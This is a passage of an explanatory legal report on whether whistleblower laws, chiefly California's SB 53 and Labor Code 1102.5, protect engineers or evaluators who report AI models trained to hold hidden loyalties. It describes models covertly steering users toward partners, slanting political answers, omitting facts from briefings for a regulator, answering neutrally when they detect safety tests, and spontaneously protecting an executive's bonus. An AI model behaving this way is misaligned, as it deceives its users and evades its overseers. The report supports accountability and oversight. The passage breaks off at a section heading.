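# Whether whistleblower laws protect people who report covert manipulation of AI models

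## What a hidden loyalty is and how whistleblower laws decide who is protected

Whistleblower laws prohibit punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, usually at their workplace. Legislators wrote most of these laws with fraud, unsafe workplaces and the misuse of public money in mind. A newer concern is that the leaders of an artificial intelligence (AI) company could order staff to train a model (the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT) to secretly serve the leaders' interests while appearing neutral to its users. An employee who reported that order could lose their job or face a lawsuit. Whether the law would protect them depends on what the order was, what harm it could cause, whom they told and which state or country's law applies.

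A hidden loyalty is an AI model's trained disposition to favour a particular person, company or cause, which its users cannot see. Researchers more often call it a "secret loyalty". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the term when a model's outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to the businesses that deploy the model, its auditors or its users. The actor may be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company itself. Both conditions must hold, so an assistant that prefers its maker's products is biased but has no hidden loyalty if the company openly tells customers about the preference.

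### How a bias gets in unseen

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, they adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model is good at predicting a vast body of text. The result makes a poor assistant, so in the second stage, called post-training, staff supply examples of good answers, grade the model's answers, and adjust the weights again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A chatbot's politeness and its habit of giving several views on a political question come largely from this stage, and a preference for one company's products could come from it too.

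No rule inside the model would record that preference. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, and security tools can flag a suspicious change to them. A model learns its behaviour from patterns in training data, so slanted examples can tilt its answers while leaving "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". A colleague who reads the code finds nothing odd, and at a large developer few colleagues look at the training examples.

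The company's published rules may meanwhile promise the opposite. OpenAI's rules, for instance, forbid its assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested how models behave when their makers' reputations are at stake. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own makers, to a degree that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such pattern. The effects were modest, at about 0.15 for xAI's models and 0.04 for OpenAI's on a scale where 1 means total favouritism towards the maker. Nobody would notice effects that small from a few conversations, and detecting them took a large statistical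 test.

They could not tell why it happened. A company might have trained for it on purpose or caused it by accident, for example by training on its own employees' writing. Or the model might have developed the tendency without anyone choosing it. These three cases look alike from outside but differ in what people at the company said and did.

### Why insiders may be the only witnesses

Auditors can't easily fill that gap. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had access to the weights and the training data. The team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors have only that access. Researchers have also trained small demonstration loyalties that this kind of questioning doesn't detect, according to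 *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

Banerjee and Aarne worry least about a systematic political slant, because standard tests find one fairly easily. This assumes that the slant is heavy and that the testers want to find it. If a company's leaders ordered the slant, they also control which tests staff run and who reads the results. Security measures such as access controls and tamper-proof logs don't help much either, because they mainly catch people acting without permission, and a change that the chief executive asked for looks like ordinary work.

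Government disclosure rules have the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, as relying on companies to disclose their own risks because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check what they disclose. Leaders who had ordered a hidden loyalty would presumably leave it out, and the public bodies would have little idea what to look for unless someone who had seen the order told them.

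### Three orders and two possible reporters

A hypothetical AI developer in California trains its models with more than 10^26 computing operations and takes in over $500 million a year, which puts it in SB 53's top category. It may or may not be publicly traded. Its chief executive gives the post-training team one of three orders.

Under the commercial order, the model would quietly steer users towards the company's own products and partners. Someone who asked for a hotel would be recommended the partner chain, with plausible reasons. Chatbot advertising already brings in money. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models, when gently prompted by the business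 deploying them, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Shoppers may be no less happy with what they buy, which makes the practice harder to detect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers marked a fifth of the products as sponsored without telling the participants, and instructed a chatbot to push those products. The chatbot changed what people bought, and they valued their purchases no less. In both experiments the push came from a written instruction, which an investigator could find and read, whereas the commercial order would build it into the model through training.

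Under the political order, the model is to slant its answers in favour of a candidate or party the chief executive supports. It describes one candidate's record a little more warmly and brings up the other's scandals a little sooner, but never tells anyone how to vote. Finke and Casper cite research in which AI models were more persuasive than expert humans who had an incentive to win, and other research in which a model's views influenced users without any attempt at persuasion. In a related real case from 2025, xAI's Grok turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza, behaviour that xAI called unintended.

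The control order concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks inside companies and government offices with their own access to files and software. The model is to put the chief executive's interests above its user's instructions. For example, it might leave an awkward fact out of a briefing for an official who regulates the company. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, so the model would have opportunities to do this.

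A model can also behave much as it would under the control order when nobody has given one. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The models reported to the company's chief executive and could read a document showing that the executive's bonus depended on an operating-income target. Their recommendations leaned towards protecting the bonus, though nobody had told them to. The executive ran the business using the model and had no part in building it. The result still matters for a whistleblower, because a developer that had given the control order could reply that its model picked up the habit by itself.

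Two people might report these orders. One is an engineer on the post-training team, an ordinary employee who received the order and can see the training examples. The other is an outside contractor paid to evaluate the company's models. The evaluator can question the model but has no access to its weights or training data, and never heard the order. The evaluator's only evidence is a set of results that are skewed in the same direction more often than they should be.

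### Five questions about any whistleblower law

Whether a statute helps either of them depends on whom it protects, what those people may report, how sure they must be, who may receive the report, and what they can get if someone retaliates. Lawyers call a report that meets the conditions on subject, certainty and recipient a protected disclosure, and punishing someone for making it is unlawful.

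Most whistleblower laws cover a company's employees in general, which would usually include the engineer. Whether they cover the evaluator varies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, identifies whether to cover contractors as a central question for AI. Covering them would make companies more accountable but would require more reporting channels and legal work.

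Whistleblower laws usually require a reasonable belief rather than certainty. The reporter must hold the belief, and a person with the same knowledge could reasonably hold it, even if it proves wrong. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of the US House of Representatives on this area of law, recommends that test in its *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, along with protecting reporters whatever their motive. An engineer who has the order in writing should meet the test easily, while the evaluator has to argue that a pattern makes the belief reasonable.

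A report can go to the employer (internal reporting), to a public authority (external reporting) or to the press and the public (public reporting). The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains that some federal laws protect only reports to listed recipients, such as Congress or an inspector general, while others also protect public disclosures. If the chief executive ordered the manipulation, an internal report may end up with the chief executive.

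Retaliation means dismissing, demoting, threatening, suing or otherwise harming someone because of a report. A worker who proves it may get the job back, along with lost pay and legal fees. The deadline for a claim ranges from 30 days under the federal workplace-safety law to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. One law for intelligence staff forbids retaliation but gives victims no way to seek relief. Many statutes cover only retaliation at work, so a company that sues its former engineer for defamation may not have broken them.

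Retaliation can also be hard to prove. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, workers must show that their report contributed to the punishment, and some other laws require more. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An employer would probably also give another reason for punishing a post-training engineer who reported a hidden loyalty.

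### Reporting a broken law and reporting a danger

The remaining question is what a person may report, which is probably the hardest of the five for hidden loyalties. Most statutes protect people who report illegal acts, but only some protect people who report dangers. Many dangers from AI are legal because legislators have prohibited little so far. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer that violates its own safety policy when releasing a model may be taking a serious risk but breaking no law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower protection did little for them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

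American law makes this worse because no single federal statute protects everyone who reports wrongdoing at a private company. Congress has legislated sector by sector, and the Congressional Research Service's *Survey of Federal Whistleblower and Anti-Retaliation Laws* (2013) already covered forty laws. The technology industry has no such law of its own, so its workers have to rely on others, such as workplace-safety law or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud.

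State laws offer some additional protection. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write that general state laws may protect a worker who reports a breach of state law, such as fraud or deceptive practices. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, and New York's is the exception.

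American statutes that protect warnings about danger commonly use the phrase "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Whistleblower Protection Act contains it for government employees, and a 2013 law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, contains it for people who work for federal contractors. In the 2013 law, "contractor" means a firm working for the government, but the evaluator in the example works for a private company. The engineer might have the better claim under that law if the developer sells its models to a federal agency and the report concerns that work.

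People disagree about how much the formula requires. Sayidali and colleagues consider it far more generous than SB 53, whose threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and note that courts have not required a looming catastrophe before an employee may speak. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that a worker may struggle to prove that a danger is "specific", because nobody can reliably say in advance when or how an advanced AI system will cause harm. These points are compatible, since the first concerns how large the danger must be and the second how precisely the worker must describe it. For a hidden loyalty, precision looks like the bigger obstacle, because the engineer knows exactly what the model has learned to do but not which user it will hurt.

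The commercial order is hard to describe as a danger to public safety, but it may well count as deceiving consumers, so someone reporting it would look to statutes that cover lawbreaking. The control order is easier to describe as a danger, especially if the model is used inside government. The political order fits neither category well, because slanting answers about an election may break no law and doesn't obviously threaten anyone's health or safety. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds includes "abuse of authority" among the subjects a good statute should cover. That phrase would suit the political order well, but it comes from laws about government work, and the engineer's chief executive holds no public office.

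## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. SB 53 requires covered companies to publish how they manage the worst risks and forbids them to punish certain employees who report problems. The hypothetical developer meets the law's size thresholds, so the engineer would naturally try this statute first.

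SB 53 protects some employees who report that their company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It also protects them if they report that the company has violated the act's transparency rules, even if nobody is in danger. In both cases they need reasonable cause for the belief. SB 53 itself protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company.

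### Hidden loyalties as a catastrophic risk

The danger route depends almost entirely on how the act defines catastrophic risk. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident. During that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

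The control order comes closest to the last item, which covers the "developer or user". The developer still controls the model, which behaves as the chief executive wanted, but the user has lost control. If an official asks an agent for every safety complaint against the company and the agent leaves out the worst one, the official is no longer directing it in any useful sense.

The company would answer that a model "evades" control when it escapes the people running it, as in fears about rogue AI. The legislative history gives that reading some support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 staff analysis, *SB 53*, lists deceiving users and evading control as separate dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's clause-by-clause legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, also takes the item to mean escape from human control. But the act does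 not define "user" or "evading", and courts must construe it liberally to serve its purposes. The engineer's reading fits the words better, though the company's is probably closer to what legislators intended.

Even if a court accepted the engineer's reading, a missing complaint would not kill 50 people. A case could meet every part of the definition if the chief executive also owned a chemical plant and an AI agent at a state emergency agency held back a warning about a leak there. But the engineer would have to connect the model's loyalty to such an event before it happened, knowing only that the model would favour the chief executive. If the agency were federal, the company could also invoke the act's exclusion for lawful federal activity, though that argument looks weak because a model that hides a warning to protect a businessman isn't doing the government's work. The act also doesn't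 apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

The item on crimes raises a different problem, because the chief executive gave the order. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the act doesn't cover a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, however large. On that view the claim fails, but the same theft would count if the model had committed it unprompted, which is an odd result for a law meant to bring out misconduct.

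The engineer could reply that the clause concerns the model's conduct, and that nobody at the company watches or approves individual conversations after training. One instruction given months earlier provides little supervision of millions of later conversations, and users can't supervise a tendency they don't know about. A court might still decide that deliberately training the model to behave this way counts as meaningful human intervention. The July text required only "limited human intervention", which describes a single instruction much better.

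### A $1.5 billion scheme that doesn't count

The commercial order shows how much the single-incident condition excludes. Suppose 100 million people use the model and each loses $15 by choosing a partner's product over a cheaper one that would have served as well. The total loss is $1.5 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold, but it is spread across 100 million purchases made on different days.

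The wording makes it difficult to argue that the training run or the model's release is the single incident, because the incident has to involve the model doing one of the listed things, and a model in training isn't taking anyone's money. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and $1.5 billion in small overcharges under one order is easily a scheme. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 drops the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

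The overcharges would also have to amount to theft. Theft by false pretense generally requires a knowingly false statement of fact that persuades the victim to part with money. A false claim by the model that the cheaper hotel is full qualifies, but praise for the partner hotel's breakfast probably doesn't, and a well-designed commercial order would rely on praise.

Stock market losses don't count toward the threshold either, because the act doesn't treat a fall in the value of equity as property damage. If the model covertly disparaged a rival to investors and caused the rival's shares to lose $2 billion, none of that loss would count.

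The political order has almost no chance of qualifying under the danger route. Swaying an election does not kill people or destroy property, and the act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, as most of the content of a slanted answer is. In discussing malicious uses of AI models, the Assembly committee's July analysis warned that people who befriend chatbots could become susceptible to "the preferred message of a handful of powerful actors", but the definition of catastrophic risk does not include this.

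### Unauthorized changes and deceived developers

The act also defines a "critical safety incident", a term that determines who counts as a covered employee and what a company must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident could conceivably describe a hidden loyalty.

One is an unauthorized modification of a model's weights that causes harm. Training a model to be loyal to someone does modify its weights, but a chief executive can normally authorize work on the company's own model. The act doesn't specify who can authorize a change, so the engineer could argue that authority belongs to the company and that an executive who secretly bypasses its rules is acting without it. That argument is reasonable if the board knew nothing, but it would fail if the board approved.

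The two parts of the act also count different harms. Lost property is enough under the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, but the company's reporting duties in the Business and Professions Code count only death or bodily injury. An unauthorized version of the commercial order could therefore be a critical safety incident when a court decides whether the engineer's job is covered, even though the company would have no duty to report it.

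The other relevant kind is a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Suppose the loyalty includes answering neutrally whenever the model recognises one of the safety team's tests. This deceives the safety team but not the chief executive, so it matters whose knowledge counts as the "frontier developer's". The act defines a frontier developer as the person who trained the model, which here is the company as a legal person. American courts generally treat what a chief executive knows as known to the company, with an exception for executives acting against its interests. Under the commercial order the company profits, so it would probably be treated as knowing. Under the control order the model may serve the chief executive at the company's expense, and then the exception might apply. Even so, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased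 catastrophic risk, so the engineer still faces the original difficulty.

### Broken promises as violations

An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 does not have to show how many people might die. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. No frontier developer, large or small, may make such a statement about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer that ignores its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

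A good framework would give the engineer something concrete to report. For example, it might promise that two people will approve every change to an unreleased model and that staff will log every training run. If the chief executive told the team to leave one run out of the log, the engineer could report the missing entry without predicting what the model would do or to whom. It would not matter whether the chief executive "authorized" the change, because the promise covered all changes.

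Whether the engineer can point to such a promise depends on what the employer chose to write. The act lists ten topics a framework must cover. The closest to covert manipulation is how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification by "internal or external parties". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI must therefore each describe defences against tampering by insiders if the company meets the size thresholds. The list does not mention backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) or hidden loyalties, and a company can comply without discussing either.

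*SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the nearly final text, notes that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. More than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed how detailed frameworks should be among the choices facing California. A framework that promises "appropriate access controls" gives an employee very little basis for reporting a violation, because almost any conduct is consistent with it.

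Leaders can also rewrite the framework, but the company must publish any material change on its website within 30 days, with a justification. If a company removed its two-person rule shortly before training a new model, an engineer, a journalist or the attorney general could see the published change and ask about it. Redactions are a bigger obstacle for outsiders. The act lets companies black out material to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and rules about insider tampering are an obvious candidate.

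The ban on false statements has limited use against covert manipulation. If a hidden loyalty creates no catastrophic risk, a company can truthfully deny having any such risk. A chief executive who announces that the model is politically neutral may be lying to millions of people, but the lie concerns neither catastrophic risk nor the framework. The act also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption may cover the press officer who drafted the announcement, and a company would surely point to that person rather than to the executive who gave the order.

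Another provision might apply even to the political order. Before releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses. If the leaders intend the model to help a candidate, a report that lists only research, writing and coding omits an intended use, and a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report violates the act. A court could easily hold that "uses" means what customers do with the model, but the argument at least doesn't require an injury, a billion-dollar loss or a promise in the framework.

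### Who can use the law

Only a "covered employee" can use the danger route, meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety. It says a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since unauthorized access to model weights is one of the incidents, while a narrow reading could include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

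Post-training engineers fall somewhere in between. An engineer who trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons is addressing the relevant risk, but a teammate who improves the model's tone or shopping advice has a weaker claim to coverage. The commercial order may well go to the team that works on shopping.

The definition of a covered employee matters less for reports of violations, because the act preserves the right of employees who aren't covered to report breaches of it under Labor Code section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. An engineer who can point to a promise in the developer's framework that the developer broke therefore doesn't need to prove that the job involves safety.

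Neither route protects outside evaluators. The July text would have stopped developers from using contracts to silence outside firms that assessed catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff. Legislators removed contractors in September, which left auditors and red-teamers, who probe models for dangerous behaviour, without protection, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Someone who evaluates models for several developers would be unlikely to succeed with that argument.

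The act also covers few companies. The Institute for Law & AI found in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above the computing threshold, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test. The real number is probably higher by now. An employee at a company that keeps its computing totals private may not know whether the act applies.

### Remedies

A covered employee who qualifies has a fairly strong case in court. The employee must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 faced this kind of dispute over motive.

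An employee can also ask a superior court for a temporary order, such as one putting them back in their job, which could restore their pay while a lawsuit runs. They need to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the act. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

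The financial penalties are weaker. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which a company at the act's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company more, since the employee can recover attorney's fees, but how much more is unclear. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the act doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, all standard in whistleblower law, and that it doesn't stop companies from requiring private arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI is less concerned, because existing Labor Code remedies apply alongside the new ones. Its reading is the better one, since the act makes the remedies cumulative, though an employee might have to litigate the point.

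In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press pointed out that SB 53 also doesn't address companies taking back equity from former employees who speak out. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, but it doesn't clearly forbid a company from cancelling equity on other grounds.

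### How the bill narrowed

SB 53 began as a broader whistleblower bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), argued that insiders often "represent the last line of defense" when commercial incentives outweigh public welfare. Legislators later added much of the wording that defeats the engineer's claim.

| | April 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
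| Employees who may report a danger | All | All | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | To rights in money or property | To rights in money or property | To property, excluding the value of equity |
| How the harm arises | No limit | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
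| Human involvement in a listed crime | "Limited" intervention | "Limited" intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Listed crimes | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |

The casualty threshold fell by half, which helps someone warning about a weapon, but every other change in the table makes a hidden loyalty harder to report. The April text would have fit the commercial order best because it had no single-incident condition and covered nearly any crime involving deliberate fraud.

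Legislators made the heaviest cuts between September 2 and 5, days before the final votes. According to the Assembly committee, they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had objected to rewriting whistleblower law "for just one industry". They argued that existing law draws a clear line at illegal acts, whereas researchers working on something new often disagree about what is risky. That is a fair complaint about the phrase "specific and substantial danger", which stayed in the final act.

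Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the San Francisco Public Press a different reason. AI companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets, and Gandhi thought protecting too many people would lead more people to misuse the protection. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved.

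Restricting the danger route to safety staff makes some sense for the risks the drafters had in mind, because people who study weapons risks are well placed to recognise and report them. But when leaders order a hidden loyalty put into a model, the best-informed person is whoever received the order, and the leaders have good reason to choose someone outside the safety team.

Critics have mostly objected to the thresholds. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that backed an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to show how much damage a risk would cause. Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, has no monetary threshold for protection. SB 53's text doesn't support the San Francisco Public Press's report that, unless a catastrophe is predicted, employees are protected only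 after someone has been hurt. Past injuries are part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine which employees are covered. A covered employee may report a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone, and any employee may report a broken framework promise immediately.

### Illinois and the first reports

Illinois copied much of this design. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and its whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law's definitions include the same three kinds of catastrophic incident and the same single-incident condition, so all three orders would meet the same obstacles on the danger route. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also limits protection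 to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Its definition of an unauthorized change to the weights requires death or bodily injury, so an Illinois engineer couldn't rely on financial losses to show that the job is covered.

California's act already requires an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), lists these as ways Illinois goes beyond California. Illinois does go further on audits and fines. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following their frameworks, a requirement that California's legislators dropped. An auditor who asks for the training log might notice a missing run without a whistleblower's help. Fines in Illinois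 reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.

Illinois's SB 315 is weaker in one respect. Morrison Foerster reports that it expressly gives individuals no right to sue under it, whereas a Californian employee can sue and recover attorney's fees. SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, according to the law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, and that may fill the gap. The framework duty also doesn't begin until 2028, so for the first year an Illinois engineer couldn't rely on a broken framework promise. Congress could override both states, since the federal draft that drops the single-incident condition would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expects SB 53 and SB 315 to be among the laws most affected.

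Starting on January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. A useful report from the attorney general would count reports of dangers separately from reports of violations. If nearly all the reports concerned developers breaking their own frameworks, that would suggest that employees think the danger threshold is too hard to meet.

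A low total would be hard to interpret because it could mean that the companies behave well, that employees are afraid, or that few of them know whether they are covered. The count would also miss concerns that employees raised only inside the company or only with a federal authority. The attorney general must leave out anything that would expose trade secrets or a covered employee's identity, and because the act covers so few developers, these omissions could remove most of the detail.

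The state's Department of Technology must also recommend, by the same date, whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the act regulates. The review doesn't cover the definitions of "covered employee" or "catastrophic risk", the two terms that matter most to the engineer.

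## General state whistleblower laws and consumer deception

An engineer whose report falls outside SB 53 can still turn to California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5. It covers employees in every industry, with no threshold for computing power or casualties and no list of covered safety jobs. The text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Protection applies even if such reporting is part of the job, which helps staff whose work is to flag faults in a model.

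Despite this breadth, the report must concern a broken law and not merely a danger, as under most state laws. For each of the three orders, the engineer therefore needs to name a law that the order breaks. The most promising candidates are the laws against deceiving consumers.

### Refusing the order

If the engineer refuses to write slanted training examples, the company could dismiss them for ignoring an instruction before they have reported anything. Section 1102.5 also prohibits employers from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation of law.

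The refusal rule is stricter than the reporting rule in one way, because it doesn't mention reasonable belief. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that an employee who relies on the refusal rule must show that the activity would have broken a law. An engineer who refuses without explanation and turns out to be wrong about consumer law could therefore lose. If the engineer also says that the order looks like illegal deception of customers, that is a report, for which reasonable cause is enough.

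The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a complaint can be a disclosure even if the person who receives it already knows of the violation. An employee of an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner that he hadn't paid her for three shifts, and he fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal ruled that she had "disclosed" nothing because the owner already knew about the wages, but the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. The engineer can therefore object directly to the chief executive who gave the order and still be protected, as can a teammate who raises the same objection a day later.

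*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) resembles the engineer's situation more closely. Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, said his manager had told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that the shop would have to mark it down and the manufacturer wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson refused and reported the scheme to the company's ethics hotline. The company told the manager to stop but left him in charge of Lawson, and later dismissed Lawson, citing poor performance.

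A federal trial court ruled against Lawson because he couldn't show that the company's stated reason for firing him was a pretext, but the California Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Under the Labor Code, the employee must show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the heavier burden then falls on the employer, as it does in SB 53 cases. An engineer who deserved a mediocre performance review could therefore still win. Since 2024, the Labor Code has also presumed retaliation if the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut that presumption.

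Section 1102.5 also protects employees whom the employer suspects of having reported or of being about to report. CalChamber's employer guide *Whistleblower Protections* calls them "perceived whistleblowers". If six people received the order, someone tipped off a regulator, and the company fired the wrong person for it, that person would have a claim. The section also protects a whistleblower's relatives. The Institute for Law & AI says SB 53's own rules lack this protection, which it considers important in the Bay Area because both spouses often work in AI there.

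The section doesn't stop an employer from acting against employees who break trade-secret confidentiality. Telling a superior that the order is illegal is much safer than taking the training examples out of the building.

### What makes a practice deceptive

The main federal law against deceiving consumers is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the three-part test the agency has used since 1983. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people do or decide about a product or service. The company's motive doesn't matter.

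California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts ask whether a practice is likely to deceive the public. Because the law covers unlawful practices, a breach of the FTC Act can also breach state law. The False Advertising Law bans untrue or misleading statements made to sell something. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids, among other things, claiming that a service has qualities it lacks. It covers transactions that lead, or are meant to lead, to a sale or lease, so it may not help someone who only chats with a free chatbot.

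An engineer who blows the whistle needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking one of these laws. The engineer doesn't have to sue under that law or show that a customer lost money.

### The commercial order as hidden advertising

The FTC's longstanding endorsement rules require people who recommend a product to disclose any payment or other connection that the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect how much weight they give the recommendation. In 2020 the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The site called its rankings objective, but the FTC alleged that it had sold places in them. The commercial order has the same effect on a customer, but the company builds the paid preference into the model instead of a ranking table.

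The model's praise for the partner hotel's breakfast probably isn't theft, but it can still be deceptive under section 5 because the company didn't disclose why the model mentioned that hotel.

Materiality is also fairly easy to show, since the chatbot in the experiment with undisclosed sponsored products changed what people bought. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, consumers are likely to suffer injury if they would have chosen differently without the deception. The changed choice therefore matters more than later satisfaction, though the company might argue that those shoppers were no less satisfied.

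The engineer's case is weaker where the model favours the company's own products, because many people would expect a company's assistant to speak well of the company, as a salesperson would. They have no such reason to suspect that it favours a hotel chain they don't associate with the developer. An engineer who reports the commercial order should therefore begin with how the model favours partners.

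### The FTC's 2026 proposal on steered answers

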